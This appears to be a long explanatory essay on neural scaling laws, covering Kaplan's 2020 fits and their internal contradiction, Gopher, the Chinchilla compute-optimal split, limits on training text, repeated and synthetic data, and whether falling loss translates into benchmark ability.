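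Experiments from 2026 weaken the idea that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks through a network, in which nothing follows a power law, and the reducible loss still fell as a power of both the amount of data (with an exponent of about 0.75) and the model size (about 1.0). For data, the squared error of the power-law fit was 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve. The exponent for model size fell as the training data became closer to real language, from 0.98 for sequences that copy only the two-token statistics of text to about 0.5 for web text.

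These experiments do not include a derivation of the power law, but they suggest two ways it could end. The network has about 50,000 links, so a walk through it involves only about 100,000 probabilities, and once a model has learned them all, its loss cannot fall further. A clean power law can therefore come from a task with a fairly small, finite amount to learn, so it is poor evidence that there is always more to learn. The law could also depend on imperfect training. Small models often fail to learn things they could represent, and Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the best possible training at every size might remove the power law in model size. Small models would then improve, and the advantage of large ones would shrink.

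*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, by Yizhou Liu, gives the most optimistic account, tracing the power laws to the design of Transformers. A model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, and interference between them adds a loss inversely proportional to the model's width. Its layers mostly do similar work and average out each other's errors, which adds a loss inversely proportional to depth. The final step, which turns the model's outputs into probabilities, learns confident predictions slowly, and this adds a loss inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. In models of the best shape, the reducible loss is then proportional to C^(−1/6), where C is training compute. When Liu fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs, the exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, close to the predicted 1, 1 and 1/3.

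Liu argues that none of the three parts of the loss above the floor will level off above zero at any finite scale. This holds only as long as the mechanisms behind those parts keep operating. For example, a model wide enough to give every feature its own dimension would have no interference between features. Layers that built on one another instead of averaging would change the law for depth, and Liu hopes such changes will make the loss fall faster. The agreement with Chinchilla's exponents is encouraging, but researchers had known those exponents for years before Liu derived them.

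These theories start from partly incompatible assumptions but predict similar curves, so the curves cannot show which theory is right. The theories also differ on what would end the power law. Only the data-manifold theory existed by the time of GPT-3, and it gave a value for the exponent but not the scale at which the law would fail.

### How far the evidence of 2020 reached

With GPT-3 included, the line covered about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A steady bend too small to detect in those data would cause an error of about 3 percent in a projection two orders of magnitude beyond them, and about 5.5 percent in a projection four orders beyond. These figures are optimistic, because they leave out breaks in the power law and because only a single run covered the last factor of 13 in compute. GPT-3's training compute was also within the range, about 1,000 to 100,000 petaflop/s-days, where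 Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to conflict.

On this evidence, a forecaster in 2020 could project the line one order of magnitude past GPT-3 with some confidence. Projecting it two orders was reasonable with an allowance for an error of several percent in the loss. Projecting it three orders, the upper end of what Branwen and Jones had in mind, required the law to hold beyond the entire range where the team that found it expected it to break down. The fit gave almost no support for the six orders of magnitude in Branwen's calculation of human-level prediction.

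## What could break beyond the fitted range

The only break that follows from the 2020 laws themselves is the conflict Kaplan and colleagues found between their equations. It arises because the recommended amount of training text grows so slowly.

### Where the 2020 laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model, with the best model size N growing as C^0.73, where C is compute. Training takes about 6N operations per token, so the number of tokens the model processes in a single pass grows only as C^0.27, or C^0.26 in the version they used for this calculation. Ten times as much compute therefore means less than twice as much text.

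Their data law, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, gives the lowest loss that a large model reaches on D tokens, even if it rereads them until it stops improving. A model that reads the same tokens only once cannot do better. Substituting D ∝ C^0.26 gives

lowest loss the data allow ∝ (C^0.26)^−0.095 ≈ C^−0.025,

which Kaplan and colleagues round to C^−0.03. Under the compute law, however, loss falls as C^−0.050. On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they have to cross. Past the crossing, the compute law gives a loss lower than the text allows, and at least one of the fitted relations must fail.

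The constants in the paper's appendix show how the gap closes.

| Compute, petaflop/s-days | Parameters | Tokens | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss for that many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1 million | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

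Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, because a slight change in the slopes of two nearly parallel lines greatly changes where they cross. Their paper's main text gives slightly different constants for data growth, which move the crossing to about 10^5 petaflop/s-days.

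GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, came within a factor of three of the central estimate. OpenAI had already moved away from the recommended split between parameters and data. For that much compute, the January formulas give roughly 500 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the data law, the lowest possible loss on 300 billion tokens is 1.64 nats, about 5 percent below the 1.73 on the GPT-3 line. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different text, but it leaves little room for improvement without more data.

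### How much a model can learn from a text

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models trained on small images and suggested an explanation. They plotted each model's loss during training against the number of tokens it had seen, alongside the data law. The small models' curves stayed far above the data law, and the larger the model, the closer its curve came to the data law.

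A small model learns only part of what it could from a text on the first pass. A larger model learns more from each token, so for a while a laboratory can lower the loss quickly by making the model bigger without adding much text. Once a model learns nearly everything on the first pass, a still larger model can learn little more from the same text.

The recommended training method also depends on this inefficiency. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a laboratory should stop training when the loss is about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach. If a single pass through the text brings the model closer than that, the laboratory can follow the advice only by using less text than it planned.

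Henighan and colleagues said they were not certain how the contradiction resolves. If their hypothesis is right, the compute curve bends near the crossing and then follows the data law. They predicted that the best balance between model size and data might change there.

Increasing data faster relative to parameters could postpone the problem considerably. Under the joint equation that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameters and data, the loss can keep falling as C^−0.044 if data grows as C^0.43 instead of C^0.26. Each tenfold increase in compute would then multiply the loss by 0.90 instead of 0.89, and the conflict with the compute law would occur at more than 1,000 times as much compute. This calculation extends the equation far beyond the data it was fitted to, but it suggests that the crossing resulted mainly from the recommended split between parameters and data, as long as enough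 text existed.

The filtered Common Crawl text in GPT-3's training mix came to 410 billion tokens. In 2020, some readers thought this was most of the usable text in the world, so they expected text-only models to gain little from scaling much past GPT-3.

### Gopher above the line

The next prominent departure from a fitted line came in December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described six DeepMind models, ranging from 44 million parameters to the 280 billion of Gopher. DeepMind trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code.

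Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size on logarithmic axes for several test texts. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the points lay close to a straight line, but Gopher was noticeably above it. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a line through the published results for the 417-million and 7.1-billion models predicts a perplexity of about 6.0 for Gopher, which scored 8.1. Gopher's loss was about 17 percent above the line. On a set of news summaries it was about 20 percent above, while on a collection of old books the power law seemed to hold.

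Rae and colleagues suggested that either Gopher was undertrained, with too little data for its size, or the trend stops being a power law at this scale. They did not choose between the two explanations. Another complication is that DeepMind had stored the parameters of its two largest models at lower numerical precision to save memory, and later found that this reduced performance somewhat.

The plot could not settle the question, because model size grew 40-fold between the last two points while the amount of text stayed the same. In the 2020 plots, loss followed a straight line against model size only when data was ample.

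### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom had helped develop Gopher, then varied model size and data together and estimated the best split of compute between the two in three ways. First, they trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs.

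| Method | Model size grows as | Data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore make both the model and the dataset about three times larger. The 2020 advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. By the first method, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

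Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new split with one large run. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's training data was more than four times as large as Gopher's and so might include more of the test material. They therefore gave more weight to question-answering tests than to the loss comparison.

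The formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of about 1.99 nats for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, training with Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and data would have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at large scale, and none at intermediate sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, so even the new split may favor models that are too large.

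### Why the earlier split was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Lowering the learning rate gradually towards the end of a run improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule designed for 131 billion tokens regardless of the run length they were studying, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than those of a run planned to stop there.

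Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and correcting one thing at a time. They did over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

| Change, added to those above | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
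|---|---|---|
| Set-up close to that of 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues obtained 0.88 before correcting for batch size. Matching the decay made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it important. The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, mattered more. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training before then or soon after, so they appeared to need more text than they did. This made the need for text seem to grow slowly with compute.

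Pearce and Song had traced much of the discrepancy to the missing embedding parameters, and they checked this explanation by training five tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The two explanations overlap because the output layer and the embeddings both take up a large share of a small model.

Later checks have supported the new split. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the third method's error bars were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments. Their corrected fit agrees with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how well the results hold when the analysis changes and confirmed the original advice.

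An apparent replication had not exposed the earlier error. Henighan and colleagues found exponents near 0.7 for images, video and mathematics as well as language, and were surprised by how universal the result seemed. But their methods were similar to those of the first study, so both studies could have had the same fault.

Porian and colleagues also found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the batch size and learning rate lowered the loss substantially for small models but only slightly for large ones. Poor settings at small scale can therefore make a compute curve steeper than it would be with good training throughout, even if the curve is smooth.

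### Three kinds of break

A point above the line can have different causes. The training recipe may be faulty, so that the laboratory has enough compute and text but uses them badly. A shortage of text, chips or electric power may also prevent the laboratory from following a sound recipe at larger scale. Finally, the power law itself may have a limit. Even with the best recipe and unlimited inputs, the loss would depart from the power law if it approached its floor or if the model had learned everything the task requires.

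Only experiments can distinguish a fault in the training recipe from a shortage of text or a limit in the scaling law itself. If changing the recipe at fixed compute lowers the loss, the recipe was at fault. If recipe changes no longer help but adding text does, the problem is a shortage of text. A limit in the law is much harder to establish, since an untried recipe might still work.

Gopher's deviation was a mixture. With the data fixed at 300 billion tokens, Chinchilla's formula becomes

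L = 1.94 + 406.4/N^0.34,

and Gopher, at 1.99 nats, had almost nothing left to gain from more parameters. Of the 1.94 nats, 0.25 come from the limited data, and better use of the same compute removed part of this. The other 1.69 are the formula's constant, which would have bent the plot even with unlimited text. On this formula, both explanations offered by Rae and colleagues were partly right. Chinchilla showed that the recipe was at fault, but it did not show that the underlying curve was straight.

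Correcting the recipe also made a shortage of text more likely, because the new split needs much more text as compute grows.

### The supply of text

Forecasts of when text will run out have moved later. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, an Epoch AI study, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that language models would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 update, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for some repetition. From the trends of the time, they projected that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if companies overtrain them. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than is best for the training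 budget, so that the model is cheaper to run.

The central estimate of available text is a thousand times what GPT-3 was trained on. By Chinchilla's first method, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 operations, or about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute. So there was probably enough text for compute to grow by more than four orders of magnitude after GPT-3, far more than some readers expected. Even the low end of the interval allows for almost four.

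By late 2026 that margin was much smaller. Training compute had grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, although not all of it went into pretraining on text. Language-model datasets double in size every eight months, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as summarized in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). At that rate, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would grow to 300 trillion by early 2027, after ten doublings. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl figures showing that the supply of web text grows only roughly linearly, while compute grows exponentially.

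The same paper lists several kinds of text that are already scarce, including languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If usable text had the same proportions, Chinese would account for about 4 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens, less than three times the number Chinchilla was trained on in 2022.

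How much a shortage of text would raise the loss depends on which formula is right. Under Chinchilla's, limited data adds only about 0.04 nats to the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens. The 2020 data law, which has no floor, puts the lowest possible loss with that much text at 0.85 nats, well below every estimate of the floor. Both calculations extend the laws at least 600 times beyond the data used to fit them. Taken at face value, they suggest that other limits on the average loss could appear before the text runs out. An average over all text can still hide serious shortages in medicine or mathematics, where a small reduction in loss might matter a great deal.

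### Repeated and synthetic text

When new text runs out, a laboratory can train on the old text again. Chinchilla's formula assumes one epoch, or complete pass through the training data, so it gives the same loss for ten passes over 100 billion tokens as for one pass over a trillion different tokens.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that, with compute held fixed, repeating text for a few epochs gave almost the same loss as using fresh text, according to *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that each further pass adds less, so the effective amount of data has a ceiling. If every pass were worth 90 percent of the one before, endless repetition would be worth only ten times the original text. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) also describes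 early studies in which repeating a small fraction of the training text made models worse.

Too much repetition also raises the loss. The model overfits, learning details of the training text that do not help it predict other text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies training with plenty of compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With a 300-million-parameter model, repeating the text lowered the loss at first and then raised it. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and even after tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. These results contradict the formula from the 2023 study, in which more repetition never raises the loss. The formula's developers knew about this problem and left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted it.

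The experiment used far less text than a commercial training run, so it does not show how many epochs a model could usefully train on a 300-trillion-token dataset. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that the penalty for repetition grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model, and is worse for smaller datasets. For a very large model trained on a very large dataset, the model's size would therefore increase the penalty while the dataset's size would reduce it.

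Researchers have found ways to get more from limited data. The same study treats ensembling, in which several models make a prediction together, as another way to use compute when more epochs or parameters no longer help. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) presents a revised formula that allows for overfitting and separates the number of examples seen from the number available. The formula predicted larger runs better than earlier formulas did on all five published sets of language-model results Bryant tested. It implies that a laboratory should train on less text for more epochs as text becomes more expensive.

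Such a repair has worked in an experiment outside language. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* studies models that predict the forces between atoms. With 1 percent of the data repeated for 100 epochs, the loss at first followed a power law in compute, then departed from it. Adding altered copies of the examples (data augmentation) restored the power law. The researchers knew from physics which alterations leave the right answer unchanged. Text has no equally reliable rule, so the result may not carry over.

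Text generated by language models could in principle be unlimited. But if each generation of models is trained on the previous one's output, errors build up and the text drifts away from what people write, a problem called model collapse. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes this risk and the growing amount of AI-generated text on the web. The article also describes companies that combine expert rules, small real samples and controlled generation. In one case, eight rules for classifying medical records, checked against 3,200 expert-labeled records, produced a model that identified a type of breast cancer with 93 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that generated labels can help with a narrow task, but weak evidence that generated text could replace trillions of tokens in pretraining.

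A model's unfiltered output contains no information about the world beyond what the model has learned. New information has to come from outside, for example from an expert who rejects mistakes or a program that checks a proof. Synthetic data can therefore make up for a shortage of text, given enough computation and checking, at least in subjects where checking is easy. Synthetic data also changes what the model learns to predict. The 2020 fits describe models trained on human-written web text and tested on similar text, so they give no reason to expect the same curve when much of the training data is synthetic.

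### Whether the 2020 argument allowed for repairs

On a strict reading, the second premise of the 2020 argument is that the fitted power law would keep predicting loss correctly. Kaplan and colleagues had shown in the same paper that it could not do so indefinitely, and their best estimate of where it would fail was just beyond GPT-3.

The enthusiasts generally allowed that something might break. Branwen had limited the forecast to two or three orders of magnitude, and Jones had listed possible obstacles. Their claim that larger models would keep improving required only that researchers repair any breaks soon enough for the loss to keep falling at a useful rate.

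Chinchilla supports this weaker claim. Less than two years after GPT-3, DeepMind found a serious fault in how the field trained its largest models and corrected it without using more compute. The estimated stock of text also turned out to be large enough for the growth Branwen and Jones had in mind. But the smooth curves of 2020 were not evidence that such a repair would be found, because they came from a flawed training method and showed no sign of the flaw. Confidence that researchers will fix such problems has to rest on their record of doing so, which in 2020 was encouraging but much harder to quantify.

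A repair also replaces one curve with another, so the old constants no longer apply. This barely weakens a general expectation of progress, but it matters a lot for Branwen's dates for human-level prediction, which relied on the constants of the GPT-3 line.

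## Whether lower loss means more ability

In the paper that presented their curves, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers should check whether lower loss leads to better results on useful tasks, which is the question behind the fourth premise. They warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", and compared the loss to the size of an economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which new technologies produced it. The comparison encouraged enthusiasts because it suggests that a small fall in loss may hide a large change in ability. But it also implies that the curve can't show what those changes will be or when they will come.

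### The last sliver of loss

The fourth premise was the only step of the enthusiasts' argument that nostalgebraist rejected. The blogger suggested that most of what people mean by general intelligence might be "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss" just above the floor. Researchers might then need far larger test sets even to measure the difference in loss between a model with these abilities and one without. The loss curve could stay smooth through every affordable scale-up while the models became hardly more intelligent.

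A model could gain an ability with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and that a model without it has a loss 5 nats higher on each of those tokens. Learning to reason this way would lower the average loss by only 0.000005 nats. Reaching the last small part of the reducible loss also takes an enormous amount of compute. With an exponent of 0.155 for the reducible loss, as in the Chinchilla formula, removing 90 percent of it takes almost 3 million times as much compute, and removing 99 percent takes about 8 trillion times as much.

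Sharma and Kaplan, whose theory ties the exponent to the number of ways data vary, had suggested a possible mechanism. The data might be shaped like a pancake, broad in some directions and very thin in others, so that only very large models could resolve the thin ones. nostalgebraist thought the thin directions might contain many of the high-level abilities that matter for general intelligence.

However, an ability that contributes little to the average loss doesn't have to be learned last. Training reduces errors on all kinds of text at once, so a model could learn the reasoning in the example above while most of its reducible loss still came from other text. The same blog post argues that because the penalty rises most steeply for the worst predictions, a model lowers its loss most by improving where it is worst. The blogger therefore expected larger models to get better at nearly everything,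 a little at a time. That makes it less likely that the important abilities all come last, though very rare kinds of text still have little influence on training. The loss curve alone can't rule out the objection.

### What GPT-3's scores measured

The enthusiasts' main evidence for the fourth premise was that GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2. nostalgebraist questioned how much of the improvement was in intelligence. On most tasks, GPT-3 with 10 to 100 solved examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model one five-hundredth its size that was further trained on each task. That training usually used more examples than the prompts, but sometimes only a few hundred. Either the prompts failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the 500-fold increase in size had added surprisingly little.

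A prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can identify the intended task. In experiments described in the blog post, a researcher writing as janus found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. Examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear to a model that could already translate. Larger models could therefore score better partly because they are better at identifying the intended task.

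nostalgebraist predicted in July 2021 that larger models would automate routine work with language and be "highly impactful, but banal". They would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, with little coming of it. The prediction about routine work has held up well. The predictions about reasoning and banality have failed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe massive improvements on complex reasoning benchmarks, and companies now use language models as agents that carry out long programming tasks.

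The blogger had also written that sudden jumps in ability were very hard to find, with GPT-3's arithmetic as the one known exception. In a note added that November, the blogger admitted to having written this without knowing about BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied and often difficult tests. In its preliminary results, performance on two of the four example tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

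These failures count against the blogger's forecast more than against the last-sliver objection. Much of the improvement in reasoning came from training after pretraining, so that improvement doesn't show that a lower pretraining loss would have been enough.

### An average of many abrupt gains

Branwen accepts that abilities can appear abruptly but still expects scaling to produce more of them. On this view, the smooth loss curve is the average of hundreds or thousands of separate learning curves, each with a plateau, a breakthrough and another plateau. The breakthroughs come at different scales, so the loss falls smoothly. For example, 1,000 skills that each lower the loss by 0.0003 nats would together lower it by 0.3 nats. No single skill's effect would be visible on the plot, because runs with different random starting values vary by about 0.02 nats.

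*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how a skill could arrive abruptly. A network can probably store tens of thousands of solved sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorizing works better at first. But web text contains far too many sums to memorize. After enough examples, the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them all, and the model can then add numbers it has never seen together.

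If such breakthroughs are spread over the whole curve, scaling will keep producing new abilities well before the last bit of loss is removed, but the curve won't show which ones. In a later online debate, Branwen argued that someone with a perfect forecast of the loss still couldn't say when a model would be able to break into computers, or how low the loss had to go to support a multi-billion-dollar business.

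Others in that debate replied that many measures of ability do improve as loss falls. For Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. This is a counterexample to the idea that loss shows nothing about ability, but it doesn't show whether lower loss would bring abilities that no existing model has.

There is little direct evidence for the averaging explanation. Many gains would add up to a smooth total whether each one was abrupt or gradual. Liu, who traces the power laws to the design of Transformers, gives a reason to think the gains are gradual. On this view, some simpler models have room for only a limited number of skills and learn them one after another, while a language model has room for every skill at once. If so, the power law doesn't imply that separate skills are learned in sequence.

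Liu also thinks good performance requires a low loss, but that a low loss may not be enough. Two models could reach the same loss, and so sit at the same height on the 2020 curves, even if one was wider and recalled more facts while the other was deeper and reasoned better.

### Benchmark scores plotted against loss

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to quantify the link between loss and ability. Finnveden plotted the GPT-3 paper's benchmark scores for eight models against the logarithm of their loss. Plotting them against model size would have been misleading, because all eight were trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the 2020 advice recommended for the small ones. Using loss assumes that two models with the same loss do about equally well on the benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained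 on little.

Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled each score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant an estimate of the best possible result. Scores in most categories improved at similar rates and roughly along straight lines, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models' results suggested it would. There were three exceptions. In arithmetic and in unscrambling words, small models made no progress and larger ones then improved very fast. On ANLI, a set of questions people wrote specifically to fool language models, only the largest model had begun to improve.

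Brown and colleagues published an average score across all benchmarks, which rose faster at the end of the curve. Finnveden found that much of this acceleration came from arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks, while the average category had about four and a half. Weighting each category equally made the acceleration much weaker.

To forecast the scores of larger models, Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, then used the 2020 scaling laws to estimate how much compute each loss would take. The S-curves, which slow down as they approach the maximum, seemed the better median guess. The main forecasts were:

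- Near-optimal scores on these benchmarks were at least about three orders of magnitude of compute away, or roughly $1 billion at 2020 prices.
- A hundredfold scale-up would probably not be enough, but another hundredfold after that might be.
- After five or six orders of magnitude, near-optimal scores were more likely than not.

Finnveden thought a model that reached this level would easily automate many tasks in customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, but probably not most economic activity.

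Google's PaLM provided the first check in April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden's follow-up post, compared its scores with the S-curves fitted to the GPT-3 models alone. PaLM's average was right on trend. It was above the curve on SuperGLUE, on the curve for common-sense reasoning and reading, and below it on question answering, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to.

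The result was good for the method but slightly weak for PaLM. Google said it had improved its training methods since GPT-3, so PaLM should have done a little better than the old trend. Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden had to infer one from PaLM's size and data, using scaling laws that the Chinchilla study had just shown to be suboptimal.

GPT-4 allowed a rougher check in 2023, at an estimated 60 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the benchmarks. The curves were first refitted to include PaLM and converted to Chinchilla's scaling laws. GPT-4 scored above the new trend on grade-school science questions, below it on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading questions that involve arithmetic, and matched it on everyday common sense. The forecast of the average was again about right, but scores on the four benchmarks were by then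 close to the maximum, which left little room for the forecast to be wrong.

Over nearly two orders of magnitude, average benchmark scores kept rising at roughly the expected rate as loss fell. This supports the fourth premise and counts against the idea that nothing important happens before the last sliver. But the benchmarks of 2020 were fairly easy for people, and Finnveden cautioned that no score on them would give much direct evidence about the ability to plan long-term or come up with new scientific ideas. The last-sliver objection could therefore still apply to the abilities that mattered most for expectations of powerful AI.

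### Whether sudden gains are real

A sudden gain on a benchmark can be an effect of the scoring. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, its expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power, so the curve for whole answers looks very different from the curve for single tokens.

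| Tokens right | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The share of whole answers that are correct barely changes and then rises rapidly, even though the share of correct tokens improves steadily throughout. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability arise this way and that a different metric can remove them.

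"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reported that models with about 100 million parameters named George Washington whichever American president they were asked for, while models with 3 billion got the order right. But when nostalgebraist gave the smaller GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue, the right name was often among their ten most likely guesses. The small models had therefore learned something about the order that scoring only the first guess would miss.

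Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also concludes from the literature that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it.

Even when a smoother metric exists, people may care about the abrupt one. A program with one wrong line in ten may not run. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, janus argued that many tasks are close to binary, so a model that doesn't do them well enough effectively can't do them. For a user, the jump is then real, even though the underlying improvement was gradual. The smoother metric is still useful to forecasters because it may show progress in small models before the jump, but only if they know which partial measure to track and what score the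 task requires.

### How often scores follow the loss

To find out how common irregular scaling is, Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that task performance scales reliably. They checked whether the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, showed smooth, predictable improvement. Scores on the other 28 were noisy, had no trend, rose and fell, got worse with lower loss, or improved suddenly.

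The 39 percent figure measures how often scores are predictable. Models also improve on noisy and breakthrough tasks, but researchers can't extrapolate those improvements from small models. Some tasks may also look irregular because the models tested were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models with a narrow range of losses, but showed one in another set with a wider range.

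Details of the set-up could change the result entirely. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores followed a clean trend, while the other's rose and fell. The two set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, models trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions in conversations, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

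These reversals came from comparing models trained on different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that when the pretraining data stay the same, loss corresponds closely to ability, even across changes in model size, architecture and tokenizer. This is compatible with the results of Lourie and colleagues, because even if models with the same loss have the same abilities, ability could stay flat for a long time as loss falls and then rise sharply.

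For the 2020 argument, a falling loss is therefore good evidence of improved ability as long as the training text stays much the same. But extending the loss curve by several orders of magnitude requires far more text, probably of different kinds, and the old relation between loss and ability may not hold for the new text.

### Small errors over long tasks

When a task requires many correct steps in a row, a small improvement per step can make a large difference to the result. janus gave an early version of this argument in the same comment. If a task takes 100 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it, a model that gets 90 percent of tokens right almost never succeeds, while one that gets 99 percent right succeeds 37 percent of the time. nostalgebraist replied that ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly with scale. An odd word rarely ruins a paragraph, and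 even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. Compounding produces a jump only if a single mistake ruins the task and scaling raises the success rate per step through the range where the chance of completing the task rises sharply.

Sinha and colleagues turned the argument into a formula. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. Setting this equal to one half gives

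H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent lets a model finish tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can create an illusion of diminishing returns. If a model's value depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, further investment could be worthwhile even when scores on short questions have almost stopped rising.

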